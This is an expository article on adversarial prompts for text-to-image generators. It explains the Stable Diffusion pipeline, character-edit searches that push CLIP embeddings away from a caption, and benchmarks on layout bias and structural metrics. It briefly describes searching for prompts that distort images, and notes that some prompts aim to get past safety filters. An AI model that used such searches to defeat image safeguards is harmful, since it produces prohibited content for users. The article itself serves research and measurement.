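# Adversarial prompts and unusual behaviour in image generators: how far a prompt can move the structure of an image

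## How a prompt becomes an image, and what makes a prompt adversarial

A text-to-image generator is a model that produces a new image from a written prompt. For example, it can turn "a photograph of an astronaut riding a horse" into a matching picture within seconds. Developers train these models on very large collections of captioned pictures, and most prompts produce roughly what a reader would expect. Some prompts produce something else, and changing a few letters can make the image match the text less closely. People now search for such prompts deliberately, by hand or with algorithms. Researchers call these prompts adversarial, a term from earlier work on fooling image classifiers.

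Much of the research on adversarial prompts is about whether a prompt changes what an image shows or gets past a safety filter, not whether it changes the image's structure. Structure is how an image is arranged, whatever it depicts. It includes the position, size and number of objects, the balance of the composition, and the amount of empty space. How far a prompt can change the structure depends on where in the generation process the text influences the image.

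### One prompt, step by step

The research group CompVis created Stable Diffusion with Stability AI and LAION in 2022. The model is old by now, but its parts are public, and researchers still test attacks on it. Hugging Face, which hosts the model, follows the astronaut prompt from start to finish in its tutorial *Stable Diffusion with 🧨 Diffusers* (2022).

A tokeniser first cuts the text into words and pieces of words and replaces each with a number. The list has 77 places, so an eight-word prompt leaves most of them free, and these are filled with padding. The generator's text encoder then turns the list into 77 vectors of 768 numbers each. Such vectors are called embeddings. They represent texts or images, and similar items lie close together. The encoder in Stable Diffusion is CLIP, which, as *oboro* (2025) recounts, learned a shared space for pictures and captions from 400 million image-text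 pairs. According to CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*, the developers kept CLIP fixed and trained the image side around it. Anyone with a copy of CLIP can therefore compute how a string changes the embedding without making an image, and some search algorithms do this.

The picture starts as random noise, which is determined by a number called the seed. For a picture of 512 by 512 pixels, the noise fills a grid of 64 by 64 cells with four values in each. That makes 16,384 numbers, compared with 786,432 in the finished image. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) proposed working in a small grid of this kind because training and sampling then take much less computation.

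The pipeline returns the same image whenever the prompt, seed and settings are the same. Changing only the seed gives a different image, perhaps with the astronaut facing the other way. Vatsa, Bharati and Singh (2026), in *Right Looks, Wrong Reasons*, define a generator as a map from a prompt to a probability distribution over images, so each image is a single draw from that distribution. If two images differ in both wording and seed, we can't tell whether the words or the noise moved the horse. Holding the seed fixed helps, but a difference between one pair of images may still be a fluke of that seed.

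Then the denoising steps begin. At each one a neural network takes the noisy grid and predicts the noise in it. Its training was a simple exercise: the developers added a known amount of noise to a picture's grid, had the network predict that noise, and penalised the squared error. Truong, Dang and Le (2024), in *Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models*, give the update in its original form. With c standing for the text, it reads

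x₍ₜ₋₁₎ = (1/√αₜ) · [ xₜ − (1 − αₜ)/√(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε(xₜ, c) ] + σₜ · n

Here xₜ is the grid at step t and ε is the network's prediction. The number αₜ, between 0 and 1, sets how much noise step t added during training, and ᾱₜ is the product of all the α's up to t. The last term is fresh noise n, scaled by σₜ. Each step subtracts part of the predicted noise, rescales the result, and adds a little noise back. The original method took about a thousand steps. Later samplers skip most of them, and Hugging Face recommends 50.

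The text influences the image through a mechanism inside the network called cross-attention. For each place in the grid, the network computes a query vector Q and compares it with a key vector K from each of the 77 text positions. It then mixes in each position's value vector V in proportion to the match, which Rombach and colleagues write as softmax(QKᵀ/√d)·V, where d is the length of the vectors. The word "horse" can therefore have a strong effect on one part of the grid and almost none on another. The pipeline has no separate layout plan, such as a list of objects with coordinates, so the words affect the arrangement only through cross-attention.

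The Hugging Face tutorial also reduces the number of steps from 50 to 15 while holding the seed and guidance fixed. The structure of the picture stays the same, but the astronaut's suit and the shape of the horse get worse. One picture is weak evidence, but it suggests that the arrangement depends more on the words and the seed than on the number of steps. Other settings do change the structure. When the width and height both exceed 512 pixels, parts of the scene repeat. Anyone comparing two prompts has to keep such settings constant, or the settings may account for the difference.

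One component remains, guidance, which strengthens the pull of the text. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced the version that nearly all later systems use. During training the developers blank out the condition for a random share of the examples (10 per cent in versions 1-3 and 1-4 of Stable Diffusion, by CompVis' account), so that one network can predict the noise both with a prompt and without. At each denoising step the sampler then obtains both predictions and combines them:

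ε̃(x, c) = (1 + w) · ε(x, c) − w · ε(x)

The first prediction is conditional on the text, the second is unconditional, and w sets the strength. Hugging Face's code uses the equivalent form ε(x) + s · [ε(x, c) − ε(x)], where s = 1 + w and s defaults to 7.5. Suppose that for one cell of the grid the network predicts 0.10 without the prompt and 0.14 with it. The guided value is 0.10 + 7.5 × 0.04 = 0.40, so guidance increases the difference made by the text from 0.04 to 0.30.

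Guidance multiplies the difference between two prompts in the same way. If changing a word shifts the conditional prediction slightly, the guided prediction shifts seven and a half times as far at every step. Guidance also narrows the range of results. Ho and Salimans illustrate this with a toy example of three classes in a plane, using the older, classifier-based guidance that their method imitates. As the guidance gets stronger, each class moves away from the others and shrinks into a smaller region. A strongly guided generator may therefore respond sharply to a change of prompt but produce very similar pictures for any one prompt.

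After the last step, a decoder turns the grid into the 512 by 512 image in a single pass. A content filter then checks the image and may replace it with a black one. This is about as large a structural change as there can be, but it comes from the filter, not from the prompt steering the generator, so a study of structure has to treat these cases separately.

### What current systems do differently

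Image generators have used different text encoders. The text-to-image model that Rombach and colleagues built in 2021 used a transformer trained jointly with the image network. Stable Diffusion replaced that transformer with a frozen CLIP encoder, but later developers found CLIP weak on complex syntax. According to *oboro*, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 combine CLIP with T5, a Google language model that better handles phrases such as "a red cube on top of a blue sphere", while Lumina-Image 2.0 uses the small language model Gemma-2-2B.

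The change had gone further by the spring of 2026. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared ten technical reports from the preceding year in *Visual Generation in the New Era*. Six of the ten systems encode the prompt with a model of the Qwen-VL family, which handles pictures as well as text. Transformers have largely replaced the older kind of denoising network. Most systems also train by flow matching, in which the network predicts the direction of travel along a straight path from noise to image, whereas older models predict the noise itself. The seed plays the same role in flow matching, but not in a system like LongCat-Next, which builds an image token by token, as a language model builds a sentence. The randomness there comes from the choice of tokens instead of a starting grid of noise.

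For adversarial prompts, the addition of a rewriter probably matters more than any of this. The rewriter is a language model that expands the user's short request into a long, detailed prompt, like those the generator was trained on, before it reaches the encoder. Wan-Image uses a 2-billion-parameter rewriter for short prompts and a larger one that reasons step by step for complicated requests. Wu and colleagues remark that good results on short prompts often depend more on the rewriter than on the size of the generator. "The prompt" can therefore mean either the text the user typed or the text that reached the encoder, and someone studying a commercial product may know only the first.

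Wu and colleagues conjecture that two commercial systems, Google's Nano Banana and OpenAI's GPT-Image-2, run a loop in which one model plans the picture, another component renders it, and a verifier sends failures back for another attempt. They call this speculative because the companies publish almost nothing about the design.

Results on CLIP-based models may not carry over to such systems. A string tuned to land in an odd place in CLIP's embedding space won't necessarily land in an odd place in another encoder's. A rewriter may correct the misspelling, drop the meaningless fragment or fill a vague request with conventional detail, so that the original string never reaches the generator. A verifier might discard the strange picture before the user sees it. These are inferences from the architecture, not measured results, and a rewriter can also introduce errors by misreading a prompt. Some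 weaknesses clearly remain in models more recent than the classic CLIP ones. Vatsa and colleagues show that GPT-Image-1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-Imagine get positions and attributes wrong in plainly worded scenes.

### Benign and adversarial prompts

A benign prompt is one written to get the image it describes, including paraphrases and plain instructions about layout. An adversarial prompt is one that a person or an algorithm chose to make the output depart from what the text would normally produce. The distinction depends on purpose and method, not vocabulary. Truong and colleagues use "adversarial attack" more narrowly, for inputs crafted to make a model generate sensitive content, which excludes a prompt that only moves the horse into a corner of the image.

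Typos are a hard case for the definition. Someone in a hurry who wants an astronaut and types "astronuat" has written a benign prompt, though the image may be odd. The algorithm in *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) searches the strings within a few character edits of a caption for the one whose embedding is least similar to the original's. Its output can look just like a typo, and could in principle be the same string. The astronaut prompt has 43 characters, and with 26 letters and the space, each can be replaced by 26 others, so there are 43 × 26 = 1,118 ways to get a single character wrong. A careless typist makes one of these errors more or less at random, whereas a search picks the one that changes the embedding most.

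So whether a prompt is adversarial depends on how it was chosen, and the same string can be adversarial in one case and not in another. This isn't a problem in an experiment, because the experimenter knows where each prompt came from. It is a drawback for the operator of a service, who has only the string and would have to watch what the model does with it. The distinction also affects how to interpret results, since the average effect of random typos is relevant to ordinary users, while the effect of the worst typo is a bound on what an opponent could achieve with the same number of edits.

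Whether a paraphrase is adversarial depends on how it was chosen. "A spaceman on horseback, photo" is benign if its writer wants that photo. If someone generates five hundred paraphrases and keeps the one that shifts the layout most, that paraphrase is adversarial, even though every word in it is harmless and a reader would notice nothing unusual. Ordinary users also try several wordings, but they keep the one that comes closest to the picture they had in mind.

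Nonsense words can be hard to classify as benign or adversarial. An invented name inside an ordinary description ("a snorvel, a small furry animal with six legs") is benign, and gibberish that someone appends to an ordinary prompt to disrupt the image is adversarial. But a nonsense word on its own describes no image, so nobody can have written it to get the image it describes. It also has no obvious normal output to depart from. It seems better to call such a prompt neither benign nor adversarial than to stretch one of the terms. One peculiarity of prompts that a model cannot interpret is that they can produce default images, which recur in response to many unrelated prompts.

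An honest request for a strange layout is benign, however strange the result. Suppose the prompt is "an astronaut riding a horse, both tiny, in the bottom left corner, the rest of the picture empty". If the generator follows it, the image is far from the generator's usual output but matches the text exactly. If the generator puts the horse in the middle anyway, the model has failed without being attacked. Such failures are common. Vatsa and colleagues give "exactly three red apples to the left of a vase with no flowers" as a prompt that is trivial for people but hard for generators. An unusual picture is therefore weak evidence that a prompt is adversarial, and a mismatch between picture and text is not much stronger evidence.

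The string found by the character search is adversarial because the search's objective was to make the image depart from the request. Using an algorithm does not by itself make a prompt adversarial. The rewriter in Wan-Image is also an algorithm, and it often changes the user's text by far more than a few characters, but its job is to bring the picture closer to the request. A search does give evidence of purpose, because its objective is written down where anyone can look it up, unlike the intentions of a person typing a prompt.

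### What an adversarial prompt may be for

People who write or search for adversarial prompts want different things, and results about one do not transfer automatically to another.

Some adversarial prompts are meant to change what the image depicts, so that a text describing a horse produces a picture of a cow, or of nothing recognisable. The character search looks for prompts of this kind. It pushes the embedding away from that of the original prompt, then scores how well the picture fits the original caption. A low score is evidence that the content changed, but it doesn't show where anything ended up in the frame.

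Others want to change how the image is arranged. The astronaut and the horse both remain, but they shrink, move to the edge, multiply, or leave half the picture empty. Content and structure can change independently, since a cow can stand exactly where the horse stood, but they will often change together, because a beach has a different composition from a rider. A claim that a prompt displaces structure is more convincing when the content has stayed the same, or when the comparison accounts for the change in content.

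Obtaining forbidden content means getting past the safety filters to produce an image that the operator's rules prohibit. Success depends on what the filters let through, and the image may have a conventional composition.

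## What a generator typically produces, and how it resists plain requests for something else

To call a prompt adversarial, we need some idea of what the generator would otherwise have produced. Anyone who has used one for a week knows roughly what to expect, such as a subject near the middle, a tidy background and flattering light, but that description is too vague to measure departures against.

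### The typical output region

Since each prompt has its own distribution of images, averaging over many prompts gives a distribution for the generator as a whole. If P(p) is the frequency of prompt p in some stated collection of benign prompts, and q(x | p) is the probability of getting image x from p under a random seed, then

q(x) = Σₚ P(p) · q(x | p)

The typical output region is the smallest set of images that contains nearly all of this probability, say 99 per cent. An image outside it is atypical. At that threshold, about one benign image in a hundred is also atypical, so a single atypical image means little.

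"Smallest" only makes sense once we decide how to describe an image. Nobody could generate enough images to map probabilities over every pixel value, but a few measurements may be enough to describe structure, such as the position of the main object, its share of the frame and the amount of empty space. Suppose someone runs 1,000 prompts with 20 seeds each and records these measurements for all 20,000 images. The region then contains the 19,800 images that lie most densely together.

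The region depends on the model, the prompts and how the user chooses seeds. A mostly empty frame is typical for prompts that ask for minimalist posters, but not for prompts that ask for holiday photographs. Someone who keeps the best of fifty seeds will find a different region from someone who uses seeds without selecting among them. In a commercial product, the prompt rewriter counts as part of the model.

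A generator's typical output region differs from its training data. Its outputs can be less varied than the training pictures, because guidance narrows the range of results, but they can also combine things that no training picture combined. Typical outputs aren't necessarily good, either. If a model nearly always draws clocks with the hands in the wrong place, a correct clock is atypical. Nor are typical outputs necessarily safe, or atypical ones harmful. A prohibited image may have an ordinary composition, such as that of a passport photograph, while a blank white canvas is harmless but far outside the region for most prompt collections.

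### Unusual overall, or unusual for the prompt

An image outside the typical output region is unusual overall. An image can also be unusual for its prompt, meaning that it differs from what the generator normally produces for other wordings of the same request or, if the generator handles every wording badly, from what the text describes. This second sense can't be defined by low probability under q(x | p), because if a certain string always yields the same bizarre picture, that picture is highly probable given the string and would count as normal.

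These two properties can occur separately, which gives four cases. The prompt "An astronaut riding a horse" usually produces a rider near the middle of the frame, which is unusual in neither respect. If the user asks for the tiny rider in the corner and gets it, the image is unusual overall but right for its prompt. If someone adds a string of odd characters to the plain astronaut prompt and gets a grey field with a strip of hoof along one edge, the image is unusual in both respects.

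The remaining case is a stock portrait produced from a nonsense word, which is an ordinary image overall but unusual for its prompt. *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) documents something close to this in Midjourney, a commercial generator, where dissimilar prompts returned the same default image of a woman with a bird in place of a hat, with only minor variations. The bird is odd, but a female figure as the main subject is an ordinary composition. A nonsense word has no paraphrases to compare it with, so there are weaker grounds for calling the portrait unusual than in the other cases. Still, an invented word gives no reason to expect a woman rather than a bicycle, or to expect the same woman from unrelated words.

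Someone who inspects images without their prompts would therefore miss the portrait and might flag the tiny rider.

### How concentrated the outputs are

Photographers tend to put the subject in the middle, and generators learn largely from photographs. *Corner Cases* (2025) puts a number on this habit for ImageNet1k, a collection of photographs for training image classifiers. The score for a class of M images with N objects in each is

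C = (1/M) · (1/N) · Σᵢ Σⱼ (1 − ‖Iᵢ − Oᵢⱼ‖∞)

where I is the centre of the image, O is the centre of an object, and the norm takes the larger of the horizontal and vertical gaps. If the frame is one unit wide and high, an object in the exact centre scores 1, and one whose centre lies on the edge of the frame scores 0.5. In the majority of ImageNet1k images the object of interest is central. The formula would work just as well on generated images, but these results concern photographs.

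In *HiddenObjects*, Schouten, Siglidis and colleagues (2026) laid 1,004 candidate boxes over each of about 27,000 photographs of scenes. They used Qwen-Image, an open generator, to paint a named object into every box, then ran an object detector to check whether the object had appeared. On average, about 78 boxes per scene passed. Objects in standard photo collections such as COCO and ImageNet's detection set crowd towards the centre. The placements that passed were much more spread out, but some bias towards the centre remained. For example, benches clustered at the bottom centre even though a bench could stand anywhere on the ground.

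This experiment shows where the generator can put an object when the software makes it try every location. The boxes cover the frame evenly, which spreads the results out. The experiment doesn't measure where the object goes when an ordinary prompt leaves the location open. The evidence for centre bias in everyday output is therefore indirect. Photographs have a strong centre bias, and some of it remains in a generator's output even when evenly spread boxes work against it.

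Schouten and colleagues also found hardly any successful placements in very small boxes, partly because diffusion models are poor at painting objects that small. A request for a tiny astronaut may fail for this reason alone. The noise predictions with and without the text differed less in failed insertions, so guidance, which amplifies that difference, had less to work with. A threshold on the difference caught 80.4 per cent of the faulty boxes after only two denoising steps.

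CLIP can be unreliable for checking where objects are placed in an image. According to *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?* (2026), an object's concept becomes weaker in CLIP's image embedding as the object moves away from the centre. A horse in the corner may therefore score almost as if there were no horse, leading a researcher to mistake a change of position for a change of content.

More evidence comes from loops in which a generator makes a picture, a second model describes it, and the description becomes the next prompt. Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025), in *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, coupled Stable Diffusion XL with LLaVA, a language model that can describe images. They started from 100 prompts that an algorithm had chosen to be as different as possible, and ran each for 100 rounds at seven settings of the captioner's randomness. One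 loop began with a prime minister studying strategy documents, passed through people reading in a library, and ended in a luxurious red room. The final images of the 700 loops fell into 12 groups, including lighthouses by the sea, gothic cathedrals, palatial interiors and city streets at night.

The finding that so many unrelated prompts ended in a few kinds of scene is better supported than the number 12, which has been given too much weight. The number comes from a clustering procedure that divides any data into groups, and the procedure was applied to the final descriptions, not the images. Some groups are broad ("sports and action imagery"), and clustering each setting separately gave more groups, mostly between 15 and 20.

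It is less clear that the generator causes the drift. Hintze and colleagues repeated the experiment with every combination of four generators and four captioners. The choice of captioner explained 13.6 per cent of the variance in how much the content changed from one round to the next, and the choice of generator only 0.2 per cent. The generators may have little influence on the drift, or all four may share the same tendencies, so that swapping them makes little difference. The analysis can't distinguish these possibilities. A loop also compounds small effects, so strong convergence over 100 rounds could come from a weak tendency in any single image. If each round preserved 95 per cent of what was distinctive about the previous scene, about a third would remain after 20 rounds and less than 1 per cent after 100.

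Other loop experiments had partly similar results. *Analyzing Recursiveness in Multimodal Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that loops starting from pictures of toilets had mostly lost the toilet from the tenth round onward, and that fire hydrants disappeared in a similar way. In *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models* (2026), the similarity between successive images generally exceeded 0.75 from the second round. This shows that the loops settle down, but not that different starting points lead to the same place.

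There is little recent evidence on single prompts. In *ACVA-Bench* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 produced three pictures each for "marriage" and "freedom". Rings and hearts recurred in the marriage pictures, and open arms or released birds recurred in the freedom pictures. Other models used different motifs. Three pictures per word is a small sample, and the layouts may have varied more than the content.

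### Asking plainly for a flat colour or an uneven split

A generator's tendency to produce similar images matters less if users can get something else by asking. A rectangle of one colour is about the simplest atypical image to request. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) claim in *Exploring the AI Obedience* that most generators fail at this and add objects, noise or texture. Their benchmark, Violin, scores each image on five measures, with 0 as a perfect score on each. Two measure the distance from the requested colour. The other three measure unwanted variation, using the spread of pixel values, the share of pixels on an edge, and the amount of fine detail.

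On single-colour prompts, the average error ranges from 0.049 for Seedream-5 to 0.091 for FLUX.1, with GPT-Image-2 at 0.051. GPT-Image-2 scores 0.006 for the spread of pixel values and 0.000 for edges, so its images are nearly flat and most of its error lies in the shade. The prompts name colours in words, but the benchmark expects the specific shade #E68697 for "pink", so a perfectly flat image in another pink scores worse. The open models FLUX.1 and Z-Image have spreads of 0.064 and 0.078, so the claim about added texture fits them much better than it fits the best commercial systems.

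Violin's geometric task bears more directly on structure. A typical prompt asks for a white circle on black, one-fifth as wide as the image, touching the left edge and vertically centred. The benchmark measures the distance between the circle's centre and its correct position, as a fraction of the image's diagonal. The correct centre is a tenth of the way across, so a generator that put the circle in the middle of a square frame would be off by 0.4/√2, or about 0.28. FLUX.1's average error over the task is 0.267, roughly what it would get by centring every shape, although other mistakes could produce the same average. Z-Image did worse, at 0.409. Qwen-Image scored 0.128 and GPT-Image-2 only 0.033, which is about 24 pixels in a 512 by 512 image. One plain sentence is therefore usually enough to make a model like GPT-Image-2 move a simple shape from the middle to the edge, and an adversarial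 prompt's effect should be compared with what such a plain request achieves.

Li and colleagues also asked Qwen-Image for two blocks of solid colour, dark red on the left and black on the right. One prompt specified an even split, another 31.5 per cent red and 68.5 per cent black, and a third 33.3 per cent red and 66.7 per cent black. The 31.5 per cent prompt produced an even split. In an image 512 pixels wide, that misplaces the boundary by some 95 pixels, too large an error to be ordinary imprecision. Li and colleagues call the tendency "aesthetic inertia". They report a similar result for a split of 13 per cent blue and 87 per cent red, which most models drew as equal halves or with a blurred boundary. They present these cases as illustrations, without failure rates, and add that GPT-Image-2 had relatively few problems in preliminary tests of this kind.

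The same case study also tested wording. Telling Qwen-Image to avoid water ripples made ripples appear. Describing a colour code as the typical colour of rusted iron reportedly improved accuracy, which the authors take as evidence that outputs drift towards familiar associations. But the code printed in the prompt, #9966CC, is purple, so the result is hard to interpret.

### Asking for impossible scenes and exact diagrams

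Lei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?*, asked for scenes that break the laws of nature. The title refers to Bertrand Russell's turkey, which expects food whenever the farmer arrives, until it is killed for Thanksgiving. Their benchmark, CF-World, has 1,092 scenarios, each in three versions. For gravity, the factual version might show an apple falling to the ground. The explicit counterfactual would state that gravity now points left and that the apple flies left. The implicit counterfactual would state only the new law, leaving the generator to supply the result.

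A vision-language model scores each picture from 0 to 1 by answering weighted questions about it. If the factual version scores below 0.5, both counterfactual versions get zero. The rule denies credit for a strange picture of something the generator can't draw normally, but it also deepens the apparent drop for weaker models. The benchmark's Prior Resistance Rate is

PRR = E[S₂] / √E[S₁]

where S₁ is the factual score and S₂ the explicit counterfactual score. Google's Nano Banana Pro averages 0.93 and 0.76, so its PRR is 0.76/√0.93 = 0.79. Despite the name, this is not the share of cases in which a model resisted a prior. Lei and colleagues call it a heuristic summary, and a model can get a low value by failing at the altered scenes for any reason at all.

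All 14 models scored lower on the altered scenes than on the factual ones. The paper suggests that stronger models may be more tightly locked into familiar scenes, citing Qwen-Image as an example. But that example depends on which model is the judge. With Qwen3-VL, Qwen-Image has a lower PRR than the slightly weaker Z-Image (0.39 against 0.42), but with Gemini-3-Pro it has a higher one (0.42 against 0.39). The commercial models also have the best factual scores and the highest PRRs, whereas lock-in should give stronger models lower PRRs.

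Image generators also often fail at more ordinary requests, such as mathematical diagrams. *MathGen* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) contains 350 problems in seven areas, including counting, angles, functions and sets, each to be drawn as a clean diagram. Scripts do most of the checking by detecting lines, shapes, colours and text in the image, and an answer counts as correct only if it meets every condition. The scripts' verdicts matched those of human judges 95.4 per cent of the time. Nano Banana Pro did best, with 53.7 per cent correct overall, ranging from 40 per cent in solid geometry to 72 per cent in plane geometry. The strongest open model, FLUX-2, got 11.1 per cent. Each model had one attempt per problem, so the scores don't show how much its answers vary with the seed.

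Several models took both tests. The CF-World scores here are those from Gemini-3-Pro.

| Model | CF-World, factual | CF-World, explicit counterfactual | Prior Resistance Rate | MathGen, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 53.7% |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 39.1% |
| Nano Banana | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 22.9% |
| Qwen-Image | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 9.4% |
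| BAGEL | 0.73 | 0.29 | 0.34 | 2.9% |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 2.9% |

### A pull towards the typical, or weak instruction-following?

The models in the table rank in almost the same order on both benchmarks, although drawing an apple falling to the left and drawing a Venn diagram have little in common. Differences in general skill at following instructions would explain this. Weakness in that skill would also explain many of the failures, without any attraction towards typical images. Vatsa and colleagues offer a similar explanation, attributing the failures to training data with almost no explicit negations, attention mechanisms ill suited to discrete logic, and evaluation metrics that score plausible pictures above correct ones.

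Lei and colleagues ran three follow-up tests relevant to the dispute on ten open models. In one, they reduced the scenes to simple symbols and asked for 33 rules in their normal and altered forms. Qwen-Image scored 0.40 on both forms, while FLUX.2-dev scored 0.53 on the normal rules and 0.52 on the altered ones. No model exceeded 0.61 on the normal rules. A generator's failure on an altered rule isn't evidence of a pull toward the normal one if it can't apply the normal one either.

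The next test dropped the rules and compared common pairs of things with pairs that seldom occur together. The models scored between 0.92 and 0.99 on common pairs and between 0.80 and 0.90 on rare ones. The gap is modest, but it is better evidence that familiarity matters, because the task is much the same for both kinds of pair. In the last test, the researchers returned to the explicit counterfactual prompts and replaced the names of objects or attributes with descriptions. If a word such as "apple" tends to produce a standard picture, avoiding the word should help. Every model's score rose, by between 0.01 and 0.09, though some of that gain may come from the extra detail in a description.

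Liu and colleagues rewrote 70 of their problems as realistic scenes, keeping the numbers and relations the same. If models failed at diagrams mainly because diagrams are atypical, a more natural setting should have helped. Of 30 models, 19 did worse and 7 did better. GPT-Image-1.5 fell from 27 correct answers to 13. But a realistic scene gives the generator more to draw and has typical arrangements of its own, so this is only weak evidence against a pull toward typical images. The errors in counting are also evidence against it. Nano Banana Pro made 17 numerical errors in that area and almost none in what kind of thing it drew.

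After Li and colleagues fine-tuned Janus-Pro-1.5 on pure-colour examples, its error fell from 0.191 to 0.045. This doesn't show whether the original errors came from the model's habits or from a poor grasp of the instruction, because fine-tuning changes both. The paper's results for Qwen-Image are inconsistent, with an improvement of 0.035 in one table and 0.004 in another.

Weak instruction-following seems to account for most of the failures on altered laws and exact diagrams. Lei and colleagues conclude that reasoning about rules is the main bottleneck. The best evidence for a pull towards typical images comes from the uneven splits, where the errors went towards symmetry instead of scattering around the requested ratio. But this evidence is ambiguous, because if the number 31.5 had no effect, the generator would still have to put the boundary somewhere, presumably in the usual place.

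A better test would keep the instruction the same and vary how rigid the habit is. Let r be the requested share of the frame, d the average share when the prompt gives no ratio, and m the average share in the images the generator makes when it does:

m = w · r + (1 − w) · d

The weight w is 1 if the requested ratio fully determines the average split and 0 if it has no effect. One can estimate w by requesting many ratios with many seeds. A low w on its own could mean either that the generator interprets the number poorly or that it tends strongly towards its usual split. Suppose that, when no ratio is requested, the generator divides two-coloured flags almost exactly in half, while its abstract paintings of two colour fields average an even split but vary widely from seed to seed. Then w should be about the same for flags and paintings if poor interpretation is the only cause, but lower for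 flags if the tendency towards the usual split also matters.

A standard formula for combining two uncertain estimates shows how large the difference could be. It gives the requested number a weight of w = τ²/(τ² + σ²), where τ is the spread of the generator's unprompted splits and σ is the imprecision in how it interprets the request. Suppose unprompted splits average 50 per cent for both flags and paintings, σ is 10 percentage points, and τ is 5 for flags and 20 for paintings. A request for 31.5 per cent would then produce an average of 46.3 for flags and 35.2 for paintings. The three split prompts given to Qwen-Image are too few for such an estimate, and their wording also varies, since the one asking for 33.3 per cent includes the phrase "a common photographic composition".

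## How to measure a change in image structure

To compare two prompts, we first have to turn each image they produce into a few numbers that depend on its arrangement and as little as possible on what it depicts. A picture of two solid blocks of colour has one structural feature to measure, the position of the boundary. A picture of an astronaut on a horse has many, because the rider can be left or right of centre, fill the frame or only a corner of it, and appear once or three times.

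### Structural descriptors

Such numbers are structural descriptors, and an image's values on them make up its structural output. *A Novel Image Similarity Metric for Scene Composition Structure* (Haque, Murshed and colleagues, 2025) defines structure in much the same way but also includes the orientation of objects.

Most descriptors start from an object detector, a model that draws a box around each object it recognises. If a box runs from x₁ to x₂ across the frame and from y₁ to y₂ down it, as fractions of the width and height, then

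position = ( (x₁ + x₂)/2, (y₁ + y₂)/2 )

area = (x₂ − x₁) · (y₂ − y₁)

A box from 0.4 to 0.7 across and from 0.2 to 0.8 down has its centre at (0.55, 0.5) and covers 18 per cent of the frame. The object count is the number of boxes with a given label. The left-right order of two objects is the order of their box centres, and *SANEval* (Pramanik, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) scores spatial prompts this way. This order can be summarised over many images with measures such as the homogenisation score, which runs from 0 for an even split to 100 for the same order every time. Box centres don't show depth, so they can't distinguish a horse in front of a fence from one behind it.

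Benchmark scores are a poor substitute for the raw descriptors. SANEval gives 1 for the right number of objects and 0.5 for any wrong number above zero. If a prompt asks for three horses, a picture of two and a picture of thirty both get 0.5, though their structures are very different.

One can measure symmetry without a detector by blurring the image, flipping a copy left to right, and subtracting the average difference in brightness between the two from 1. Without the blur, every blade of grass that doesn't match its mirror image would lower the score.

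Empty space is the share of the frame where nothing stands out, which requires a saliency map. Such a map gives each point a value for how much it differs from its surroundings. Zou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Aesthetic Image Generation via Composition Transfer*, compute one as

F(x, y) = ‖ m(x, y) − g(x, y) ‖

where m is the plain average colour in a window around the point, and g is an average over the same window that gives nearby pixels more weight. In a flat area the two are equal and F is 0. They designed the map to copy a composition from one picture to another with a different subject, so it carries little information about content. As a measure of empty space it has a drawback, because the inside of a large red balloon is as flat as the sky and would count as empty. An earlier form of their equation uses the average colour of the whole image for m. The balloon's interior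 then stands out, but so does the sky if the balloon covers most of the frame. Whoever uses such a map has to fix the window size and the threshold for "empty" in advance, since both affect the result.

### What the usual scores capture

Studies of image generators often report general-purpose scores. In *RA-ClipScore*, Lu, Kucherenko and colleagues (2026) say that existing diversity metrics typically don't measure object position or layout explicitly.

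Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, introduced a score for how well a caption fits an image:

CLIPScore = 2.5 · max( cos(c, v), 0 )

Here c is CLIP's embedding of the caption and v its embedding of the image. The cosines mostly fall between 0 and 0.4, so the factor of 2.5 stretches the scores to about 0 to 1. The score is good at detecting wrong objects. When one noun in a caption was swapped, for example "motorcycle" for "bicycle", the true caption scored higher 87.2 per cent of the time.

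The caption "an astronaut riding a horse" doesn't specify where the rider is. A rider in the middle and a rider in the corner fit it equally well, so even a perfect measure of fit would give them the same score. CLIP also compresses the whole image into one vector. It first computes a vector for each patch of the image, as Lu and colleagues point out, but the standard score discards these and much of the information about location with them. The score may still fall when an object moves off-centre, because CLIP registers it less strongly there.

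CLIP can also compare two images directly, using the cosine similarity between their embeddings. Haque and colleagues tested this on a photograph of water, trees and sky in horizontal bands, comparing the original with a noisy copy, a blurred copy and a copy turned on its side. Only the turned copy has a different structure. For all three scores in the table, higher means more similar.

| Score | Noisy copy | Blurred copy | Copy rotated by 90° |
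|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP similarity | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| LPIPS, converted to a similarity | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| SCSSIM | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.09 |

Turning the picture on its side lowered its CLIP similarity to the original less than adding noise did. This result comes from one photograph, but CLIP similarity also stayed high when Haque and colleagues rotated, zoomed and panned a larger set.

LPIPS comes from Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*. It feeds both images through a network trained for another task, usually classification, and compares the activations position by position. *Optical Flow for Video Super-Resolution* (2022) gives the formula as

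LPIPS = Σₗ (1/HₗWₗ) Σₕ,w ‖ wₗ ⊙ (Fₗ(h, w) − F′ₗ(h, w)) ‖²

where Fₗ and F′ₗ are the two images' activations at layer l, on a grid of Hₗ by Wₗ positions, and the weights wₗ adjust each channel to match human judgements. Those judgements concerned patches of 64 by 64 pixels, a size that Zhang and colleagues chose to focus on lower-level similarity. LPIPS does respond when the horse moves, but it also responds when the grass has a different texture. Two images of one prompt under different seeds have different grass everywhere, so a high LPIPS distance between them says little about layout.

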